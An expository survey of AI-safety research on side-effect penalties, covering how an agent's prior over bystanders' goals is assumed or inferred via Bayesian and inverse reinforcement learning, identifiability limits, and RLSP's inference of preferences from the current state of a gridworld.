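# Inferring a prior over bystanders' goals from the environment's current state and human data

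## The probability distribution over bystanders' goals in side-effect penalties

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI system makes to its surroundings while carrying out a task that did not require it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, because its reward covered the box but not the vase. Designers cannot list every possible side effect in advance, so several research groups have added a general side-effect penalty, which lowers the system's reward when its actions reduce what others can achieve.

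The acting agent is the system whose side effects are at issue. Bystanders are people or other agents who share its environment and are affected by its actions but did not set its task. They can lose out even when nobody means them harm. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to help one user in small grid-shaped rooms that a bystander also used, and measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened next. Helping the user reduced that influence in 27% to 96% of the generated rooms, depending on the conditions. They add that an assistant often does not know bystanders' goals, and that these goals vary widely.

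A penalty for spoiling people's prospects therefore needs a goal distribution, which gives the probabilities that the acting agent assigns to bystanders' possible goals. A designer can choose it arbitrarily, most simply as a uniform distribution, which gives every listed goal the same probability. The designer can instead use a learned goal distribution, estimated from evidence about people, and this choice can reverse what the agent protects.

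### States, rewards and values

Most of this work describes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states (where the tools lie, whether the door is open), a set of actions, and dynamics. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. A reward function assigns a number to what happens. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

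The value function V gives, for each state, the total discounted reward that someone can expect from there on under a given policy:

V(s) = expected sum of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the one after, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the value of the present state. A bystander's goal is itself a reward function, one that scores states of the environment, and each goal brings its own value function. Locking a workshop wipes out most of the value for someone who wants to build a cabinet and changes nothing for someone who wants a nap. This is how a side effect becomes a number: it is the drop in V for whoever has the goal in question.

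### The augmented reward

A group at the University of Toronto put bystanders' value functions directly into the acting agent's reward. In the basic version by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, the acting agent works alone until it reaches a terminal state, where its task ends, and only then do the bystanders begin. On every ordinary step it receives α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′). On the step that ends the task it receives

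α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

r₁ is now the acting agent's own reward function, applied to a move from state s to state s′ by action a. The sum runs over a finite set of possible value functions. For each one, V(s′) is how good the final state s′ would be for a bystander with that value function, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. P(V) is the goal distribution, with each goal represented by its value function. It need not specify the number of bystanders, because each V may belong to a different person, or all of them may be guesses about one person.

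Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". The agent ignores everyone else when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and ignores its own task reward when α₁ = 0.

The formula also rewards the agent for improving other people's prospects. To penalise harm only, the group replaced V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state, so that gains over the starting point are not rewarded. Another variant replaces the average with the worst case, the lowest V(s′) among all value functions with probability above zero, so it depends only on the distribution's support.

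The variants lead to different behaviour. In the published version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), six agents with different entrances had a single doll to play with, and the acting agent had a uniform distribution over their value functions. It left the doll close to most of them when it used the average, and minimised the distance to the farthest agent when it used the worst-case rule. With the harm-only rule, it left the doll where it had found it, because any move would have hurt agent 6.

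The clearest numbers come from Craft-World, a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, and from a version of the formula in which both agents act at the same time. There the acting agent receives a share of the bystander's expected reward at every step, and the distribution covers reward functions rather than value functions. Each agent must fetch wood, a hammer and the only key, build a box in a locked factory, and leave. The bystander follows a fixed script. Alamdari and colleagues held α₁ at 1 and varied α₂:

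| Caring coefficient α₂ | What the acting agent does | Its reward | Bystander's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below about 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| between 0.011 and 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | lets the bystander use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key leaves the acting agent 1 worse off but spares the bystander a loss of 90, so the agent starts returning it at a small weight on the bystander, α₂ = 1/90. Above α₂ = 1, the agent also gives up 8 so that the bystander gains 8, which leaves the total unchanged.

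The bystander's goals matter as much as the weight the bystander receives. In one of the 2022 kitchen experiments, the next cook had a peanut allergy and the acting agent did not. An agent that considered only its own possible future tasks, as in the method of Krakovna and colleagues, took one step to clean up, and the next cook still could not use the kitchen. The agent with the bystander's value function took two steps and disinfected the kitchen.

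### An assumed distribution

The Craft-World agent succeeded because the experimenters wrote the bystander's reward function and gave it to the agent. In the experiments where bystanders come later, they trained simulated bystanders beforehand and used the resulting value functions in P(V). The 2022 paper states that, for ease of exposition, the acting agent is either certain of the future value function or considers only a few. These experiments test how an agent uses a goal distribution it is given, but not whether it could have obtained one.

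Alamdari and colleagues list as a limitation of the 2021 version that they had not tried to work out how to acquire, represent or compute with a realistic distribution. They assumed that one could come from watching the environment, growing familiar with it over time, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they developed none of these methods. The 2022 version adds a warning that an inaccurate distribution may encourage behaviour that fails to accommodate others or actually harms them. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents the formula as a way to respect a diversity of human values, but P(V) is still an assumption.

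The same gap exists in the work that inspired them. Krakovna and colleagues reward the acting agent for remaining able to carry out some unknown future task. Each task is to reach one particular state, and they give all states equal probability. This went wrong in one of their test environments, where a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a human who will eat it. Many of the equally weighted tasks require uneaten sushi, so the agent took the dish off the belt.

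Their remedy was to compare the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, and to ignore tasks that would have become impossible anyway. But a small example in their appendix shows that the agent's incentive to interfere also depends on the probabilities assigned to tasks. Suppose the world will move irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it. Without the comparison, the agent has an incentive to interfere whenever the probability of task 0 exceeds (1 − γ) times the probability of task 1. At γ = 0.99, this incentive disappears only if task 1 is at least 100 times as probable as task 0, so it remains under a uniform distribution.

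Krakovna and colleagues propose learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback as a direction for further work. Elsewhere in the paper, they say it is unclear how well an agent can learn to avoid side effects from human oversight, and they expect this to depend on the variety of situations in which people provide that oversight.

### One workshop under two distributions

A small example shows how much the choice of distribution matters. An acting agent is tidying a workshop that a bystander will use next. The bystander has one of 100 possible goals. If the agent takes away the workshop key, one of those goals, such as building a cabinet, loses 10 units of value. If it throws out some scrap wood, another goal, such as making a sculpture from those particular scraps, loses 200. Leaving the key and keeping the wood each reduce the agent's own reward by 1 unit. Both caring coefficients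 are 1, and there is no discounting.

| Distribution | Item | Probability of the goal | Loss if the bystander has it | Expected loss | Does the agent spare it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Key | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | No |
| Uniform | Wood | 0.01 | 200 | 2 | Yes |
| Learned | Key | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Learned | Wood | 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | No |

The two agents use the same formula and the same caring coefficients but do opposite things. If the learned probabilities are accurate, the uniform agent protects a heap of rubbish and locks out a bystander who probably needed to get in. If they are wrong and the bystander is a sculptor, the learned agent destroys 200 units of value to save itself 1 unit.

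The uniform agent's decision depends on how the designer lists the possible goals, so the uniform distribution is not a neutral choice here. Suppose the designer had listed twelve projects that need the key instead of one, for 111 goals in all, and that each of the twelve loses 10 units without it. The expected loss from taking the key would then be 120/111, or about 1.08, and the uniform agent would return it, even though nothing about the bystander has changed.

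Raising the caring coefficient does not solve the problem either. Setting α₂ above 5 makes the learned agent spare the wood as well, and setting it above 10 makes the uniform agent spare the key. But the coefficient multiplies every expected loss equally, so a high value also makes the agent take extra trouble to protect dozens of goals that nobody has. The worst-case rule makes this problem worse. If all 100 goals start out with equal value, an agent following the rule spares both the key and the wood, but the most fragile goal on the list determines what the agent may do, however far-fetched that goal is.

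Some researchers prefer not to form beliefs about people's actual goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective that rewards an AI system for people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. They cite arguments that human goals change, that observers cannot identify them, and that predictions of them remain uncertain. One of their axioms requires all possible goals to count equally, which protects people with unusual goals but makes the result depend on which goals are listed. They suggest deriving the list from the generic human goals that large language models encode. Other researchers have replaced goals with empowerment, an abstract measure of control over the environment, but Alamdari and colleagues raised a related worry that features no human cares to control might influence this measure. It is therefore hard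 to avoid relying on knowledge of what people tend to want, even in methods meant to avoid estimating it.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Learning a goal distribution usually means applying Bayes' rule, which has three parts. The prior is the probability of each goal before the agent has seen any evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given goal were the true one. The posterior is the probability of the goal once the evidence is in:

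P(goal | evidence) = P(evidence | goal) · P(goal) / P(evidence)

The denominator only makes the posteriors add up to 1. The learned distribution in the workshop is a posterior of this kind. Starting from a uniform prior, the cabinet-maker's and sculptor's goals each have probability 0.01, and they end at 0.6 and 0.001. The evidence must therefore be 600 times as probable if the bystander is a cabinet-maker as it would be if the bystander were a sculptor. Several weak pieces of evidence can together produce a ratio this large, because the ratios for independent pieces multiply. Ten independent traces, such as a worn hook where the key hangs, a half-finished drawer on the bench and dust on the scrap heap, give a factor of 1,024 if each is only twice as probable under the cabinet goal.

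A long run of weak clues can thus produce a confident distribution, but that distribution can be wrong if the agent wrongly treats the clues as independent or misjudges how people with each goal behave. A goal with a prior of zero also keeps a posterior of zero whatever the agent observes, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood.

Researchers have drawn on three sources for such a distribution. The first is the state of the environment when the acting agent starts work. People have already acted there, so what they left intact or put in order is evidence of what they want. The algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) uses this evidence to infer a reward function from one observed state. The second source is records of human behaviour, and the standard tool for inferring a reward function from them is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The third is the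 expectations that language models have learned from human text. These can serve as a prior before the agent has observed anybody, so they are a natural replacement for the uniform prior.

### Tests with inferred goals

Penalties that take a goal distribution as given and methods that infer goals both exist, but separately. The decisive experiment would learn a full distribution from evidence, put it into the penalty, and check whether bystanders fare better than under a uniform distribution. No published study on side effects appears to have done this, though research on automated driving and robot navigation, which also has to predict where people want to go, may include such an experiment. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) aims to infer another agent's policy by observing that agent's environment, and leaves complex joint policies learned from other agents to future work.

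*Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to such a test. It starts from the simultaneous version of the Toronto formula and replaces the assumed reward functions with one that the acting agent infers by IRL while watching a simulated bystander. The acting agent then maximises a weighted mix of its own reward and the inferred one, with weights that change according to whether it or the bystander stands to lose more. In Pacman, where the acting agent earns points for attacking a ghost, the sympathetic agent attacked the ghost less often than a selfish one and still won more games. In two gridworlds, it gave up a little reward to open a door that the bystander could not open.

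The inferred rewards were less reliable than the agent's behaviour. An open door helped the bystander in both gridworlds, but IRL gave it a weight of +10.8 in one and −2.3 in the other, where the benefit arrived later. The agent still opened the door in the second world, because IRL had correctly inferred that the bystander liked collecting pellets, and there was a pellet behind the door.

Two years later, in *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues ran the older method on new layouts, where it was not always so lucky. In one adversarial game it failed to infer that the bystander minded being attacked, and its harm rate was 0.45, only slightly below the selfish agent's 0.50. Their new method models the bystander by analogy with the acting agent's own values, and its two versions reduced the rate to 0.24 and 0.17. In a door-opening game, the older method again gave the open door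 a negative weight and opened it at a rate of 0.17, against 0.40 and 0.38 for the new method. The second comparison is less trustworthy because a benchmark with a hand-written analogy between the two agents' goals reached only 0.19. The analogy is also a strong assumption, and Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when the bystander's goals are more varied than the agent's own or of a different kind.

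All of these agents used a single estimated reward function per bystander, which puts all the probability on one goal. This need not matter much for the simultaneous formula, which averages the possible rewards at each step. A single reward function equal to that average would give the same result as the full distribution, although IRL normally returns a best fit rather than an average. A full learned distribution would make the most difference for the harm-only and worst-case rules, because an average hides which goals would be harmed. So far, experimenters have run these rules only on distributions they supplied themselves.

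## Theory: what human behaviour can and cannot reveal about goals

Bayes' rule requires a likelihood for each goal, and IRL gets it from a behavioural model, which predicts choices from a reward function. The simplest model assumes people always take the best action, but a single mistake would then permanently rule out the true goal, so most work uses models that allow for error.

### From choices to probabilities

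A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

P(a | s, goal) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ open to the person in state s. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward they can expect if they take action a and then act as well as possible. β measures how reliably they pick better actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows their choices approach the best possible.

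This formula can be justified in more than one way. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it as the most random behaviour possible for someone who, on average, comes within a certain distance of the best reward. Economists instead assume that people choose their best option, but that each option has a random extra appeal that the person sees and the observer doesn't. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one particular distribution of this appeal leads to the same formula. The economists' reading is a useful warning about side effects, because what looks like a mistake may be a want that the observer has no data on.

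The likelihood of a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, is the product of the probabilities of each choice and each resulting transition. The transition probabilities do not depend on the person's goal, so they cancel when the observer compares goals.

Suppose a visitor enters the workshop from the earlier example and can walk either to the key hook or to the scrap heap. The hook is worth 2 units more than the heap to a cabinet-maker, and 2 units less to a sculptor. With β = 1, a cabinet-maker walks to the hook with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and a sculptor does so with probability 0.12. One walk to the hook therefore multiplies the odds of the cabinet goal by e², about 7.4, and each further independent walk to the hook multiplies them by the same factor.

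| Prior for the cabinet goal | Walks to the hook | Posterior if β = 1 | Posterior if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The prior matters a great deal when the observer has seen only one choice. The assumed reliability of choices, β, also matters a great deal. After three walks, an observer who expects reliable choices is fairly confident of the cabinet goal, while one who expects erratic choices still favours the sculptor.

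Maximum causal entropy IRL uses a slightly different behavioural model, in which the person maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness in their choices. This makes a plan that fails after one mistake less attractive. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route on which they might miss a connection.

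When the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting this model means matching the demonstrators' average feature counts. The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and works out how someone with those weights would behave and how often, on average, they would encounter each feature. If demonstrators step on the carpet 0.2 times per trip and the model predicts 1.5, the algorithm lowers the weight on carpet. It repeats this until the predicted and observed averages agree.

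That procedure returns one reward function, but a side-effect penalty needs the whole posterior, which Bayesian IRL provides. In the second row of the table, the best single guess is "sculptor", and an agent with only that guess would ignore a 7% chance that the visitor needs the key. However, Jeon and colleagues note that exact inference is often intractable, so researchers approximate the posterior or settle for the best fit.

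### One person's goal and the spread of goals

A probability of 0.5 for the cabinet goal may mean that the agent is unsure of one visitor's goal, which more watching would reveal. It may also mean that cabinet-makers and sculptors visit the workshop equally often. An agent that tidies up before an unknown bystander arrives needs to know how common each goal is among visitors, and it cannot learn that from one visitor, however long it watches.

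Hierarchical inference estimates the share of cabinet-makers from the behaviour of many demonstrators. It assumes that each demonstrator's goal is drawn from a shared distribution, and fits that distribution to everyone's behaviour. Suppose 100 visitors each make one choice and 70 walk to the hook. If a share p of them are cabinet-makers, the expected fraction at the hook is 0.88p + 0.12(1 − p), which equals 0.70 when p is about 0.76. This value becomes the prior probability that the next visitor is a cabinet-maker, and one walk to the hook raises it to 0.96.

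If an observer instead treats the same 100 choices as one person's behaviour, the 40 surplus walks to the hook multiply the odds against the sculptor's goal by e⁸⁰, leaving it with practically no probability. The agent therefore throws out the sculptors' wood, even though about a quarter of visitors are sculptors.

Pooling of this kind is common. The standard likelihood in Rawat and Rust's survey covers many individuals but gives them all the same reward parameters, so it treats differences between people as part of the random extra appeal. Barnes and colleagues fitted a shared route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of IRL. A shared function can recommend good routes without revealing how many travellers want something unusual.

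In 2012, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, and separately Choi and Kim, extended Bayesian IRL to several demonstrators with a shared prior. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) instead sought a prior that makes new goals quick to infer. Their algorithm trains a neural network that assigns rewards to images. For each training task, it adjusts the network to a few demonstrations, then measures how probable other demonstrations of the same task are under the adjusted rewards. It tunes the network's initial weights until this short adjustment works well across tasks.

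The tests took place in simulated houses, where an agent had to walk to an object or carry one from place to place. There were 1,004 training tasks, and each new task came with five demonstrations.

| Method | Success on new tasks in familiar houses | Success in new houses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned starting point, before any demonstrations | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| One reward function trained on all tasks, then adjusted | 60.8% | 73.3% |
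| No earlier tasks | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| Learned starting point, then adjusted | 77.3% | 82.6% |

Training one reward function on everybody's tasks did worse than ignoring those tasks, much as in the pooled workshop. In a separate navigation game, learning from scratch did as well as learning with a prior once there were 20 or more demonstrations, so a good prior helps most when evidence is scarce.

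A penalty could not yet use this prior as a distribution over goals. Xu and colleagues interpret the starting point as the mean of a bell-shaped prior over the network's parameters, but they call this a coarse approximation for a deep network. Nobody can read from this prior what share of people want the key. The first row of the table is also discouraging for an agent that must act before seeing the bystander do anything, because it would have only the starting point to go on.

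### Different goals, same behaviour

More data cannot settle every question about a person's goal. Two people might both build a cabinet whenever the workshop is open. One wants the cabinet, while the other dreads the job but would face a heavy penalty for skipping it unless the workshop was locked.

| Outcome | Wants the cabinet | Dreads the job |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the cabinet | 10 | −5 |
| Leaves it unbuilt, workshop open | 0 | −15 |
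| Finds the workshop locked | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of losing the key | loses 10 | gains 5 |

For both of them, building is worth 10 units more than not building, so at any β they build with the same probability. But an agent that takes away the key harms one and helps the other.

The two reward functions differ by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory these additions cancel, except for a term that depends on where the person starts. The value of every option in a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the person's choices stay the same, and the value of the state becomes V(s) − Φ(s). In the example, γ is 1, and Φ is 15 when the workshop is open and 0 otherwise.

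Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and a transformation that moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. The same holds for maximum causal entropy behaviour. Perfectly optimal behaviour reveals even less, because it shows which option is best but not by how much. Errors are informative because, under Boltzmann choice, the logarithm of the ratio between how often people choose two options equals β times the difference in their Q-values.

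They also show, more encouragingly, that if the environment stays the same and the behavioural model is correct, all reward functions that fit the behaviour rank policies in the same order. A robot that took over the cabinet-building could use any of them. But this guarantee only covers comparisons between policies that start from the same conditions. A side-effect penalty compares the bystander's prospects in different states that the agent might leave behind, and that comparison depends on Φ, which behaviour does not reveal.

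The guarantee also no longer holds if the dynamics or the discount factor change even slightly. Two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can then be as far apart as possible, at a distance of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale that Skalse and Abate use.

Recent theory has extended these limits without removing them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the basic reason, which is that if two rewards generate identical data, no estimator based on that data alone can tell them apart. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the shaping result for much more general sets of states and actions, with an added ambiguity about actions the person never takes. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies environments shared by several agents. Its goal is to recover a reward that approximately preserves the agents' strategic behaviour, rather than the exact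 reward, but even this can be impossible when the learner observes only one fixed pair of policies.

Economists often reduce the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every state, which fixes the rest. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can still fit past behaviour perfectly but mispredict what people will do when circumstances change. In the workshop, it would mean assuming that leaving the cabinet unbuilt carries no penalty, which is what we are unsure about.

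Watching people in more than one environment is a better option because it can narrow down the reward, as Cao and colleagues showed in 2021. For example, we can tell someone who wants the cabinet from someone who dreads the job by whether they unlock a locked workshop. The most useful evidence about a side effect is therefore people's own choice of whether to have it.

Without such evidence, the agent's choice depends on its prior. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that if two theories make the same predictions, no data will change their relative probability. Suppose the agent's prior is that people are nine times as likely to want the cabinet as to dread it. That ratio stays the same however often people build, and the expected loss from taking the key is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5, or 8.5. The agent therefore leaves the key, but only because of its prior.

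### Goals and planning errors

The results so far assume that the observer knows how people turn goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, biases included. The observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone.

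Any reward function is then compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that connects them. The usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and show that some absurd explanations come out close to the simplest possible:

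- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and simply does it.
- The person hates everything they do, and their planner always picks the worst option.

They also show that flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward function gives an explanation of about the same length. So simplicity cannot distinguish someone who pursues a goal sensibly from someone who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, citing evidence that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what counts as irrational.

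These explanations would undermine a side-effect penalty. If the agent assumed that bystanders want nothing, it would incur no penalty for taking the key. If it gave equal weight to a goal and its opposite, and computed values from the person's actual behaviour, the gains and losses would cancel and the penalty would be zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals. People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". Boltzmann rationality with a positive β is one such assumption, and it rules out the person who always fails. But it is too crude, because human errors are systematic, and an observer who assumes they are random will mistake a repeated bias for a preference.

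Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build specific biases into the planner. Their simulated people may have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed noodle shop is open. They may also discount hyperbolically, which makes them prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. The observer infers preferences, beliefs and biases together.

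In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without this kind of bias infers that they prefer doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues allows for temptation as the person passes the shop, and gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café. That is only slightly better than even, but it would keep a penalised agent from dismissing the café. When 120 people judged explanations for similar walks, they also rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible.

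This shows that a modest set of assumptions can produce inferences that people find reasonable, but it does not refute the theorem, since Evans and colleagues chose the list of biases themselves. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to a treasure hunt, using an explicit goal prior and Boltzmann choice to infer another player's goal and beliefs. Its predictions of how long participants would watch the other player correlated at 0.83 with how long they actually watched.

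### Wrong models of choice

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how much error IRL can tolerate. Skalse and Abate work this out for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data. The Boltzmann model still recovers the correct ranking of policies if the observer has the wrong β, but it tolerates no other error. It tolerates more if the observer only needs to know which policies are best, since it is then broadly enough that people choose the best action most often. The maximum causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on the randomness bonus, and the model of perfect choice tolerates no error.

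Assuming the wrong discount factor is a particular problem because it distorts the inferred value of later rewards. Suppose someone with γ = 0.8 is indifferent between 8 units on the next step and 12.5 units on the third, since 12.5 × 0.8² = 8. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 will conclude that the later reward is worth only 8.2 to them, rather than 12.5. The observer therefore undervalues impatient people's long-term projects, and a penalty based on these values protects those projects too little. Hyperbolic discounting makes the problem worse because no single γ fits it.

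Skalse and Abate prove that arbitrarily small errors in the discount factor γ or in the assumed dynamics can make the inferred reward differ from the true one by about 0.5 or more on their 0-to-1 distance scale. In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

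But these are worst-case results, which show that some reward function leads to a large error, not that a typical one does. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof about small disturbances in the observed behaviour relies on reward functions very close to zero, which describe people who hardly care about anything. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of choice caused large errors but better models reduced them. Improving a crude model therefore seems worth the effort.

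### Evidence beyond demonstrations

People reveal their goals in other ways than by carrying out tasks. Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of behaviour as a reward-rational implicit choice, meaning an approximately rational choice from a set of options that the observer may have to reconstruct:

P(choice | r) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(choice)))

Here ψ is a "grounding" function, which translates each option into a trajectory that the reward function r can score. For an ordinary demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have followed, so no translation is needed. When someone switches a robot off, the options are to press the off button or do nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the robot stopping where it is, and doing nothing corresponds to whatever the robot was about to do. The same scheme covers comparisons, physical corrections, spoken instructions, praise and punishment.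 It also covers the state in which people have left a room, which the gridworld experiments use.

If the signals are independent given the reward, the observer multiplies their likelihoods. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative while the robot knew little, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later.

Whether a bystander stops the agent can also help distinguish between goals that demonstrations cannot tell apart. Suppose the agent reaches for the workshop key while the bystander is watching and able to stop it. Stopping it is worth 10 units to the person who wants the cabinet and −5 to the person who dreads the job. With β = 0.2, the first stops the agent with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.27. If both goals are equally likely at the start, seeing the bystander stop the agent once raises the probability that they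 want the cabinet from 0.5 to 0.77. Seeing a thousand finished cabinets would have left it at 0.5.

The weak point in inferring goals from behaviour is the assumed set of options. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who has to guess this set may get it wrong, and Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that such errors are catastrophic in some cases. The set is especially hard to guess for bystanders. A bystander who does not object may be content, may not have noticed, or may not know that objecting is possible, and one who arrives after the agent has finished never had the option to object.

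### What a penalty can still use

To compute a side-effect penalty, we need to know how much worse off the bystander would be in one final state than in another under each plausible goal, but we do not need the exact reward function. Adding the same constant to all of a goal's values is harmless under the average and harm-only rules, because their rankings of final states depend only on differences between values. The worst-case rule compares the values of different goals with each other, so it needs a common zero point and a common scale, neither of which behaviour reveals.

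Scale is also a problem for the average rule, because it compares the bystander's loss with the agent's own reward. The observer can infer only β multiplied by the differences in Q from a person's choices. If the observer assumes β = 1 for everyone, a person whose true β is 0.5 will seem to care half as much as they do, and the penalty will protect them half as much. People who choose erratically, perhaps because they are tired or confused, would therefore get less protection than people who choose carefully.

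A finite list of goals avoids much of this ambiguity, because the designer specifies a complete reward function for each goal, including its scale. The agent then only has to use behaviour to distinguish between the listed goals, and it can calculate the losses directly. However, this means the designer settles the ambiguity when writing the list, and a goal missing from the list gets no protection.

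Moderate errors often do not change the agent's decision. In the workshop, the learned distribution gave the key an expected loss of 6 units, while leaving it would lose the agent 1, so leaving it would still be the better choice if the true figure were only a fifth as large. An error like the one in the discounting example, which shrank 12.5 to 8.2, would make no difference. An error of sign, like IRL's error about the open door in one of Senadeera and colleagues' gridworlds, is more serious because the agent may then count a harm as a benefit.

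## Gridworld experiments: inferring preferences from a single state

An agent that arrives after people have left cannot observe their choices, but it can observe the state of the environment they left behind. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) presents RLSP, a method for inferring people's preferences from that state.

In the main example, Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door, and its reward function covers only the door. A vase stands on the shortest route. The robot can predict that taking this route will break the vase, but its reward function doesn't penalize that. It can infer from the current state of the room, where the vase is intact, that Alice probably wants the vase left unbroken. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she hadn't cared, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. The robot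 can't infer whether she likes walking on the carpet, because the carpet looks the same either way.

The current state of an environment is particularly useful evidence for avoiding side effects. People forget to mention preferences that are already satisfied, but an agent can infer them from how a room is arranged. Doing nothing is often a reasonable default for a similar reason, since most changes to a well-arranged room make it worse.

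The other clue to people's preferences is the effort needed to produce the current state. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of a visitor who finds an elaborate house of cards and immediately takes care not to knock it down. The visitor has probably never seen one like it, but cards don't end up stacked that way by chance, so somebody must have cared enough to build it.

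Alice is the robot's operator, so these experiments infer the preferences of the person who sets the task, not those of a bystander. But the inference only requires that someone acted in the room before the robot did, so it could also work for earlier bystanders, though not for those who have yet to arrive.

### What an intact vase reveals

Some invented numbers show how strong this evidence can be. Suppose someone who is indifferent to the vase breaks it on 20% of trips across the room, and someone careful breaks it on 1%. If trips are independent and nobody replaces a broken vase, the probability that the vase is intact after n trips is 0.8ⁿ for the indifferent person and 0.99ⁿ for the careful one.

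| Trips past the vase | Chance it is intact if she is indifferent | Chance it is intact if she is careful | Ratio in favour of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 71 |

After ten trips, an observer who began with even odds puts the probability that the person is careful at 0.89. An observer who began by thinking only one person in ten was careful would put it at 0.48. A vase that nobody passes gives no evidence of care, however long it has stood there.

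Besides the vase's condition, the observer therefore needs to know how often people had the chance to break it and how likely they were to break it by accident. RLSP calculates both from a model of how the world works and how people choose.

### Deriving the algorithm

RLSP works in gridworlds, small grids in which a computer can list every state. The robot knows the dynamics and has a list of features, such as the number of broken vases. The reward for a state is a weighted sum of its features, r(s) = θ · f(s), where θ contains the weights. Alice acts for T steps and leaves the room in the observed state s₀. Her choices follow the maximum causal entropy model from IRL, so each θ assigns a probability to every possible trajectory.

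Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, first describe a method that should work but would take far too much computation. It would go through every possible reward function, simulate what Alice might do if she had it, and keep the reward functions that can lead to the observed state. RLSP instead looks for the weights that make the observed state most probable:

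p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

The sum runs over all trajectories τ that end in s₀. This is the only difference from ordinary IRL, where the trajectory is given and no sum is needed.

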